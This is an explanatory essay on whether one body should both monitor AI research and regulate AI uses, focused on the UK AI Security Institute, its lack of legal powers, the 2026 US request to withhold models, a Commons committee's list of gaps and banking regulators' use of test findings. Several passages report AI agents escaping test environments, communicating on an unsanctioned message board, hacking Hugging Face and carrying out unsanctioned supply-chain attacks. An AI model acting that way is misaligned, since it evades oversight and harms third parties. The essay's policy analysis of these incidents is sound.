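# Separating the monitoring of AI research from the regulation of AI applications

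## What is monitored, what is regulated, and which powers can be separated

Governments have two jobs concerning artificial intelligence. One is to monitor what AI research is producing, and the other is to make and enforce rules for particular uses of AI, such as scoring loan applicants or reading medical scans. A *monitoring body* gathers and assesses information about AI research, including what the newest models can do, how fast they are improving, and how they behave in demanding tests, and reports its findings. A *regulator* has legal power to make binding rules, enforce them, or both. A *sector regulator* does so for a single field, such as banking, medicines or aviation, and its rules also cover the AI that firms in that field use.

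Whether one institution should both monitor AI research and regulate AI applications depends heavily on legal powers. A body that tests models may lack the power to demand access to them, and a body that can demand access may lack the power to stop a release. Calling all of these abilities "oversight" makes them easy to confuse.

### What a monitoring body watches

Most monitoring concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and at its broadest it tracks how their abilities are changing. Researchers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and scores collected over months or years show how quickly an ability is growing and who has it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, draws on tests that this British government body has run since November 2023. More recently, the institute compared closed models with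 open-weight ones, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. On cyber tasks, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

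Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is a cruder measure, but it is a number, and lawmakers have used it to decide which models a law covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations.

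Monitoring bodies also collect reports of incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. Some incidents happen during testing. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

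Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, is the hardest to observe. When a model is public, users complain about it, outside researchers probe it, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an internal model produces no such evidence, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

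Regulation of an application, by contrast, starts from its use. A credit-scoring tool belongs to a lender, serves one purpose and affects identifiable applicants, so an official can ask whether it treats them fairly. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, describes how Sweden's Equality Ombudsman investigated a state-owned bank's use of an algorithm to calculate the credit risk of people over 60 in 2018, and the bank changed its rules. For diagnostic tools in Britain, the study points to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the Care Quality Commission (CQC). Both already deal with the makers of diagnostic devices and know how hospitals fit such devices into care, knowledge that a team of model testers would lack.

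The testers can see capabilities that the sector regulators cannot. A general-purpose model acquires its capabilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues argue that these capabilities are therefore "not visible from any single application". An official who examines only the bank's loan tool has no reason to ask whether the underlying model can help someone break into a power station.

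### Where the idea comes from

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) set out an early, detailed version of the idea in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote that technical progress kept surprising governments because officials learned about AI mainly by occasionally convening experts, which was too slow and haphazard. Governments use inflation figures to steer the economy but had nothing comparable for AI. Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

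Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure the behaviour of AI systems already in use and the progress of AI research. Their model for the first was work on face recognition. In 2018 an academic project, *Gender Shades*, found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were periodic audits, and Whittlestone and Clark proposed producing such results continuously. Officials could follow research progress through publication counts, benchmark scores, the size of datasets and the amount of compute behind notable results.

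Under the proposal, governments would set the objectives for monitoring and keep the core data and tools, while universities and companies would do part of the work under contract. The smallest version needed only extra money for teams in existing agencies that already did something similar. Larger versions needed a new team or even a new department. The paper warned that a government might set up a "measurement body" that had no connection to the officials who make decisions and produced information that none of them needed. To avoid this, it recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question that somebody in government had asked.

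Monitoring could help regulators. Developers update AI systems constantly, so a product that meets a standard in January may fail it in June, and only repeated testing would catch the change. Published rankings would give buyers a reason to prefer fairer or more robust products. Tracking research would give officials time to consider rules for an application before it reached the market.

Whittlestone and Clark included testing whether products comply with the law among the uses of monitoring, and did not ask for monitoring to be separated from regulation. They also ruled out privileged access to company information, except that some security work might draw on classified data or on what companies shared in confidence. Officials would otherwise see only what an ordinary customer sees. This limit makes the scheme easy to start, but it also means that officials would see little of internal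 deployment.

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute went further, in a study supported by the British government's culture and digital department. It observed that OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and that private trackers of AI progress depended on whatever developers chose to disclose. A government could do better because it can act as a trusted intermediary and, if necessary, legislate. The institute suggested legally requiring companies to disclose information about systems above some threshold of risk if they would not volunteer it. It also wanted the government to ask to be notified of large training runs. It favoured tracking compute because compute is much easier to monitor than data or talent, but warned that more efficient methods could make compute a poorer guide to what a model can do.

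The study's more lasting contribution was to ask which monitoring belongs at the centre of government and which belongs with sector regulators. Sector regulators have inspections, incident reports, protected whistleblowers and "sandboxes", in which a company tries out a product under supervision, as well as the context to interpret what they learn. This arrangement works less well for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build, because regulators examining the same model separately would duplicate work and make conflicting demands of the developer. The institute therefore suggested a central function with direct relationships to the developers and to the regulators. It called this function "regulatory", but most of the work it described was handling information, and it left open which statutory powers that work would require.

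Governments have since set up bodies of roughly this kind. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries. The first, in Britain, the United States and Japan, could not order a pause or impose a sanction, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute had changed its position again. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), it now thought Britain should have a dedicated AI regulator able to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it identifies harm.

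### Five powers

A legislature can grant the powers of public oversight one at a time, and it helps to consider them in order of how much they require of a company.

Observing demands nothing of developers and generally needs no statute. Officials can read papers, run public benchmarks and buy access to a product. A developer may also agree to give them further access. The AI Security Institute tests models before release under such agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that when access is voluntary, the most cooperative companies may supply most of the information, making it unrepresentative.

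An *information power* lets a public body require a company to provide data, documents or access to a model, but gives it no say over what the company does next. Stein and colleagues give an example from outside AI. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 empowers the Office for National Statistics to make businesses answer its surveys, but the office is not generally seen as their regulator.

A power to demand information still depends on observation, because officials must know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper found this problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that members of the US Congress introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers to supply code, training data and model weights on request, but officials might never learn of a company that uses its model only internally. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in January 2026, reduced the problem by requiring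 large developers to register.

Publishing and advising can change behaviour even though neither is binding. After *Gender Shades*, IBM updated its face-recognition system to reduce the bias, though the researchers had no power to order the change. Official bodies often take care not to go beyond publishing and advising. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) set out the practices that the institute considered most urgent and added that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements". If companies still come to treat such advice as mandatory, it becomes *de facto regulation*, meaning that it has the effect of binding rules although the body that issued it has no legal power to make them.

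*Rule-making* sets legally binding requirements for others. A rule can exist without anyone able to apply it. Narayan (2026), the British minister for AI, recalled in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate. It began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

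Enforcement ranges from fining a company after a violation to blocking a product before release. A *conduct power* is the legal power to tell a company what it must or must not do, and blocking a release is its strongest form. According to a University of Surrey press release, the US Department of Commerce used this power in June 2026 to require Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July.

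Laws already divide these powers, sometimes by neglect. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States or China. Most had provisions on testing or reporting, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. Almost every body that evaluated models lacked the power to act on its findings. In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has separate headings in its list of gaps for access to models, incident reporting, controls on internal deployment and a "power to stop".

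### Degrees of separation

Monitoring and regulation can also be separated to different degrees. Suppose testers discover that a popular general-purpose model started giving wrong drug doses after an update. With the least separation, the testers and the inspectors who enforce medical rules are different staff in one office. The testers tell the inspectors in conversation, and the same manager decides what to test next and which company to pursue. If the two groups are separate offices of one body, each with its own head, the testers have to refer the matter formally, but the chief of the body still sets both budgets and settles their disputes.

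Two bodies under one minister have their own leaders and staff, and a company can deal with one without dealing with the other. But the minister can usually still set priorities for both and press one to help the other. The US Department of Commerce is arranged this way. It imposed the licences on Anthropic, and it includes NIST, which ran the face-recognition tests. A legally independent body is more separate, because a statute fixes its functions and limits what a minister can tell it to do. The drawback is that, in the drug-dose case, the testers may need express permission in law to disclose the fault if they learned of it from material the developer gave them in confidence.

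The degree of separation does not determine who holds which power. An independent body may only be able to observe and publish. Two teams in one office may work under a *use restriction*, a rule against using information given for monitoring to punish whoever gave it. Such a rule can separate monitoring from regulation more than creating a new organisation would.

### Research or application? Three cases

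The usual way to divide monitoring from regulation is by time. Research comes first, and the rules for applications apply after release. Many laws assume this sequence, which fits drugs, cars and some AI products, but not models that their developers never release.

Companies give internal models access to their own systems and use them to write code, run experiments and build the next model. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI had written about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Developers often run these models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Because no customer buys these models and no hospital or bank relies on them, no sector regulator has an obvious reason to examine them.

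Laws differ on whether a developer's internal use of its own AI counts as research. As it stood in January 2026, the EU's AI Act excluded research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but its definition of "putting into service" included supply for a provider's own use. The Act's scope clause mentioned general-purpose models only in connection with the market, but one of its recitals treated a model as being on the market once its provider had built it into a working system. Kwon and Casper conclude that most operational use inside a company would fall under the Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open. California and New York defined deployment as making a model available to a third party, but separately required large developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries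 of the risks from internal use. Neither state said how much use counts as "extensive", although some of the duties depend on that word.

Better drafting alone cannot settle when deployment begins, because a model can pass from experiment to daily reliance in small steps, without anyone deciding to deploy it. A regulator whose powers begin at deployment could therefore intervene very late, and the AI Security Institute now sees risks emerging earlier, during development.

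Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, raises a different problem because the research output is then also the product. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, adapt it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Stein and colleagues explain that somebody still receives data about a model's use when a cloud company hosts it, but that such data is difficult to collect at scale when people run the model on their own machines, because the hosts are then many and small. A sector regulator can still control a bank that uses the model, since the bank needs a licence whatever software it runs, but it has no such power over a private individual. A power to stop is therefore most useful before publication. Open-weight models trail closed ones by an estimated four to seven months, so testers who find a dangerous ability in a closed model today give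 regulators some warning that it may be freely downloadable within the year. The estimate comes from cyber tasks alone, and the warning could be longer or shorter in other fields.

A general-purpose model inside a hospital product looks like the easiest of the three cases. For example, a small company might build a program on a large developer's model to draft patient notes and suggest diagnoses. The product has a medical purpose and a company responsible for it. The distinction between research and application works reasonably well here, provided that it separates the model from its use and does not depend on dates. Health regulators can judge whether the program is safe on a ward, but they are badly placed to judge the model, which its developer may change without notice and supplies to many other businesses.

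An error in the program might come from the small company's design or from the model itself, and a health regulator that sees only the program may be unable to tell which. A fault in the model may also turn up in a bank's chatbot and a school's tutoring software, and so not belong to any single sector. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed its central function for this situation. Officials in that function would collect concerns from the separate regulators, look for a common cause in the underlying model, and question its developer on behalf of all the regulators.

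## The UK AI Security Institute: a monitoring body without legal powers

Britain's nearest equivalent to that central function is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its staff test the most capable models, often before their public release, and report their findings to ministers, allied governments and the developers. Of the five powers described above, AISI uses only two, observing and advising.

### Status, money and staff

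In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers have since reorganised the departments. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), went to the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November AISI's website still placed it in the old department, so it is uncertain which department it formally belongs to.

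The choice of department can matter in practice because AISI's functions are not set by a statute of its own, so the responsible minister can change its budget and priorities. If AISI has moved to the business department, that minister is also responsible for helping companies grow, including those that build and sell AI. The old department had a similar dual role.

AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It also gives grants to outside researchers from a fund of more than £15 million. Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Few regulators could hire such a team, and many of its members could presumably earn more at the companies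 whose models they test.

AISI's staff have close ties to both government and industry. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now advises the Prime Minister on AI. AISI can therefore get a worrying result to the top of government quickly. These ties also make it less detached from ministers than an independent body would be, and from developers than an inspectorate usually is.

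### How a test works

A developer offers AISI a model for testing, usually in the weeks before release, and they agree on what the testers will see. AISI says that its collaborations also give it "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. This matters because testers can learn little from a finished model about how the developer trained it or what the developer's own tests found.

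The testers then examine the model for several kinds of risk. For cyber misuse, they measure how much it can help someone carry out an attack. They test its safeguards separately by trying to get past the protections meant to stop it from helping, since a model that refuses to write a dangerous program may still be able to write one, and a clever prompt may get past the refusal. For autonomy, they test whether a model can do AI research by itself, copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Others study how reliably models behave as intended, whether people could keep control of a model that did not, and how models might influence what people believe.

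AISI publishes many of its tools, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations. An evaluation written in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them and a scorer that marks the results. Because the software is free, a developer or university can run the same kind of test and compare its figures with AISI's. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model, so they have to rely on AISI and the developer for those results.

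Findings go to the developer, which can fix a weakness before launch, and AISI says that it supports companies' "safety-related decisions". They also go to policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and some reach sector regulators, including banking supervisors. No recipient has a legal duty to act on them. AISI publishes some findings, such as its results on GPT-6 Astra and its count of unsanctioned actions by AI agents during tests.

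AISI also turns its findings into general advice, such as its October 2026 list of urgent safety practices, though it said it did not wish to "mandate requirements". The list could still become de facto regulation if insurers, customers or ministers began to treat it as the minimum, but AISI's dependence on developers makes this less likely. A company that felt it was being regulated by stealth could stop sending its models, and AISI's advice would be less useful without that access.

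### What depends on goodwill

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the new department, pointed out that a developer who cooperates only by choice can still launch a model without letting AISI test it first, keep quiet about an incident, or do nothing when official testers disagree with the company about a model's safety.

Disagreement over an assessment is perhaps the hardest of these to solve by goodwill. Suppose AISI's testers break a model's safeguards in an afternoon, and the developer replies that few real users would have the skill to do the same. Both may be acting in good faith, but the developer still decides whether to launch, and AISI can only repeat its warning, take it to ministers or publish it. If AISI publishes, the developer may share less next time.

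Onwurah's letter concerned an incident in July 2026, in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. She asked the government what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. AISI and the developers voluntarily published accounts of agents that broke out of tests that summer, but we can't tell from voluntary disclosures how many other incidents companies have kept to themselves.

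Developers can also limit what outsiders publish. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcript). Some redactions protect real secrets, which a statutory inspector would also have to respect. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company has more say over what counts as a secret.

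Leading developers have voluntarily let AISI test their models since 2023. In return, they get free work from skilled testers and some credit with the public. They may also be more candid with AISI because it cannot fine them. Events in autumn 2026 showed that AISI's access depended on a foreign government's goodwill as well as the developers'.

### The withholding of autumn 2026

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government, which has its own testing centre, had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the Politico report the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before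 partners received the models, and described this as the policy for "every new frontier model".

Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1. It announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The withholding may therefore have begun before the request became public. OpenAI declined to comment.

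The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed the story, developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The two newspaper reports are seventeen days apart, but AISI's testers could have gone without any particular model for a longer or shorter time. The reversal only restored permission, and developers remained as free to refuse AISI as they had been in August.

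Testing before release is useful because the developer can still change the model or postpone the launch. Even a short delay in giving testers access can remove this benefit. If the model is released while they wait, they can still examine it afterwards, but users will already be exposed to any weaknesses the testers find.

The White House made a request, and the reports mention no formal order. The companies still had reason to take it seriously, because they had seen in June, with the Commerce Department's licence requirement, what a formal order could look like. AISI had no comparable power over them, and Britain could respond to the US government only through diplomacy.

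A British law would have helped less than it first appears. Parliament could require any company that sells AI in Britain to submit its models to AISI, and fine one that refused. Yet a company subject to both a British requirement and an American prohibition might delay its British launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. An information power is a good remedy when a company does not want to be tested, but a weaker one when the company's own government objects. In that case, an agreement between the two governments would probably do more.

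The British government seems to have drawn a similar lesson. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported on the day of the reversal that ministers were preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation.

### The law that did not arrive

AISI was supposed to have a firmer legal basis by now. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, said Labour would work to make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. Those commitments included letting governments test models before release, so such a law might have given AISI a legal right to the access it has to request.

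The government then told Parliament that it agreed AI-specific legislation was needed. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, it promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, and to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role". Such a statute could have protected AISI's existence and independence without giving it any power to make companies hand over their models.

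By July 2025 ministers had shifted their emphasis to existing regulators. When an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, the reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), began from the principle that these expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. A minister gave much the same answer in May 2026 to an MP who asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough. The minister added, in the exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government powers over chatbots that no regulator yet covered.

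Regulation at the point of use does not cover models that developers use only internally, or abilities that nobody has yet built into a product. Under the ministers' answer, AISI still depended on developers' consent in these cases.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government presented itself as a leader in AI regulation but was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

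### "Guardrails for growth"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry on 13 October 2026, two days after the reported American reversal. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked them how they worked with AISI. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

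Five weeks later, on 18 November, the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689). It praised AISI's work as "invaluable" and said that the voluntary cooperation and skilled staff behind it needed protection. It also observed that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. The table matches each gap with the kind of power or law needed to close it. This classification is based on the five powers described earlier and was not made by the committee.

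| Gap identified by the committee | What would close it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | A political decision, then rule-making |
| No statutory powers for model access | An information power |
| No independent verification of safety claims | An information power and qualified outside testers |
| Insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Rule-making and a conduct power |
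| No requirement for safety evidence before release | Rule-making, with a conduct power if release depends on the evidence |
| No mandatory incident reporting | An information power |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A conduct power |
| Insufficient safeguards for irreversible release | Rule-making and a conduct power |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Changes to the law on compensation |
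| Insufficient protection for whistleblowers | Changes to employment and confidentiality law |

The committee treats access to models and verification of safety claims as different problems, and a law could solve one without the other. Parliament might give AISI the right to run its own tests on every frontier model without making anyone responsible for checking a developer's claim that its internal security is sound. Or it might require developers to hire outside auditors but give AISI no access.

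The committee's concern about internal deployment extends to training and containment, which means keeping a model inside its developer's test environment. It cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. A right to test models shortly before release would come too late to prevent such harm. Months before release, somebody would need to know what a company was doing with a model and have the authority to require better containment or less reliance on it.

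British officials also have no general power over frontier AI that they could use to stop the release of a model they concluded was too dangerous. The committee is right to list irreversible release separately, because a developer cannot recall published weights. Whoever holds the power to stop a release therefore has to use it before publication, on evidence that may still be disputed.

The committee states that "AISI is not a regulator" and assigns decisions about acceptable risk to the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers. Giving these powers to a separate regulator or a minister would fit this division of labour more easily than giving them to AISI, which would then both measure the risk and decide what to do about it.

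The committee does not expect a single law to be enough and describes five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would change AISI's position, because developers would have to prove that their models were safe, and AISI's findings would become evidence of what they knew or ought to have known. Companies might then be keener to see AISI's results or more reluctant to let it test their models.

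By convention, the government has two months to respond to a Commons committee, so its formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until January 2027.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter. The government published it the next day, and AISI posted it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. Their central judgement was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

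They also judged that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof these methods would work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. The warning is based on expert judgement, and they stated their uncertainty about it. It carries weight because AISI has seen models and development methods that outsiders have not, but this also means outsiders can check only part of the warning.

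On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister, that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He then offered four principles to start an international conversation. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how well developers manage the risks. And AI should serve the public good.

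*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out a plan to seek agreement on these points during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and said that Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill.

AISI had no legal powers, but within a day its assessment had become the basis of Prime Minister Burnham's public position, and he credited AISI by name. It helped that he was already preparing for the G20, that developers had told him they were worried too, and that Byrne's committee had reported a fortnight earlier. The letter went to the Prime Minister partly because Britain had no frontier AI regulator to receive it. Burnham chose to answer quickly and in public, but he had no duty to respond, and another Prime Minister could have ignored the letter.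 His principles resemble several of the committee's recommendations, but they give neither AISI nor any other British body new legal powers.

### Three options for Britain

One option is to keep AISI as an adviser, as the government has done since 2023. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* defends a version of this option. The think tank would make AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers, but argues against turning it into a regulator. AISI would advance the science of evaluation, promote international standards for safety tools, and support outside assessments of models and of developers' practices.

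The argument for this option is that developers tell more to researchers who cannot punish them, and that such researchers can report a tentative result without it being read as an accusation. Independence would also protect them from a minister who disliked their findings, but it might reduce their influence. AISI's founders chose to build it inside government, and a body at arm's length might find it harder to get the Prime Minister's attention in a single weekend. The main objection is that an advisory body cannot make developers give it access. AISI could do little when Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos 5.1.

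Parliament could instead give AISI only information powers. This option has no obvious advocate in Britain. The old plan for a statutory footing was the closest to it, but that plan's stated aim was to support voluntary work. Burnham's principle of transparency would be closer if ministers made it law. A statute would need to specify which models it covered, whether companies' duties began before internal use or only before release, and whether testers could demand versions without safeguards. Companies that already cooperate might welcome such a law because it would subject their less open competitors to the same tests.

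Information powers need a penalty for refusal, which complicates this option. If AISI imposed the fines itself, it would take on part of a regulator's job, and its testers might end up collecting evidence for a case against the company whose model they were studying. Parliament could avoid this by leaving penalties to a court or another regulator. Developers might still respond by handing over only what the law required and withdrawing the informal help they now give AISI. Most of the committee's gaps would also remain, as the table shows, and Britain would still have no power to stop the release of a model that AISI found to be dangerous.

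ControlAI, a campaign group, objects that companies' commitments remain voluntary and wants to turn AISI into the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The proposal is attractive because the people who found a fault could quickly order a fix, without first having to persuade another institution. ControlAI says, correctly, that the government had already promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. But a statutory body need not be a regulator, and the plan the government described to Parliament would have strengthened voluntary collaboration.

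The proposal would also have AISI judge decisions it had helped to make. Its staff now advise developers on safety before launch. If they later had to decide whether the same developer had broken the rules, they would have a reason to defend their earlier advice, and the developer would have a reason to tell them less. AISI would need lawyers and inspectors as well as researchers, and some researchers might leave. ControlAI calls its proposed regulator independent but would place it under the technology department, where a minister could still press it to treat a company leniently because the company was about to invest.

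A separate regulator would avoid some of these conflicts and could be combined with either of the more modest options for AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute now favours a dedicated regulator. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The new body would need to understand frontier models, and Britain has few people who do. It could compete with AISI to hire its own testers or rely on AISI's findings. If it relied on AISI, developers would want to know in advance which of their confidential disclosures to AISI the regulator would be allowed to see and use.

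## How British sector regulators use central findings: the case of banking

Some British regulators already use AISI's findings, though none of them regulates frontier models themselves. In 2026 the financial authorities used test results on AI and cyberattacks to advise the boards of banks and insurers. Their publications show how much they drew on AISI and how much of the advice is binding.

### The division of labour since 2023

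The present arrangement dates from a government white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers decided against creating an AI regulator and instead asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields under their existing powers. The principles covered safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision. They had no statutory force, although ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to have regard to them when parliamentary time allowed.

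Regulators working separately could easily miss risks that cross sectors, so the white paper also promised central functions. The government would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, scan for new ones, and check whether the whole arrangement was working. It would also help regulators interpret the principles consistently, support innovators with testbeds, educate businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad. A banking supervisor would therefore receive shared analysis of AI risks instead of having to produce all of it alone.

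Several of these functions exist in some form, but they are spread across several bodies. AISI, founded eight months after the white paper, tests frontier models and anticipates what they may soon do. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supplies intelligence on threats. Ministers and regulators coordinate partly by letter. In January 2026 ministers wrote to the Bank of England about safe AI innovation, and two of its deputy governors, Breeden and Woods (2026), replied on 1 April to the Chancellor and two other cabinet ministers. Regulators themselves provide some of the support for innovators. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples from the regulator's AI Lab, live testing scheme and "Supercharged Sandbox".

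It is unclear whether the government still maintains the risk register. In July, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), told Parliament which public bodies had helped the Bank to understand frontier AI. He named AISI and the NCSC but did not mention a register.

Three authorities oversee British banking. The Bank of England protects the stability of the financial system as a whole, largely through its Financial Policy Committee (FPC). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The separate Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the PRA and FCA to make rules for the firms they supervise, demand information from them, restrict their business and fine them. They have no such general powers over companies whose business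 is developing AI.

The banking regulators accepted their role in the arrangement without asking for an AI law. In 2024 the Bank of England and the PRA told the government that their existing framework had proved well equipped to handle firms' use of AI.

### From a cyber test to a financial risk

In April 2026 AISI published an evaluation of the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, drew on this evaluation and on AISI's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Two years earlier, the best models could complete only short, self-contained cyber tasks. The new models could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable systems with little human help, work that would take skilled professionals days. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a challenge that involved working out how a piece of software functioned, compared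 with about 12 hours for a human expert. Recent models also completed both of AISI's harder "cyber ranges", simulated attacks on small company networks that no earlier model had finished.

Nobody was defending those networks, whereas a real bank employs people to notice intruders and shut them out. The FPC therefore accepted that the results did not prove that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target. AISI pointed out that the tests may also have understated what the models could do. When it measured how long a task each model could reliably complete, it set a fixed limit on text per attempt. The longest task in the set took 12 hours, so a model that could already complete tasks of nearly that length had little room to show further improvement.

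As well as relying on AISI, the FPC took its estimate of the general pace of progress from METR, an independent research organisation that measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. In March 2025, METR estimated that this length doubled about every seven months. By early 2026 it had revised the figure to about four months.

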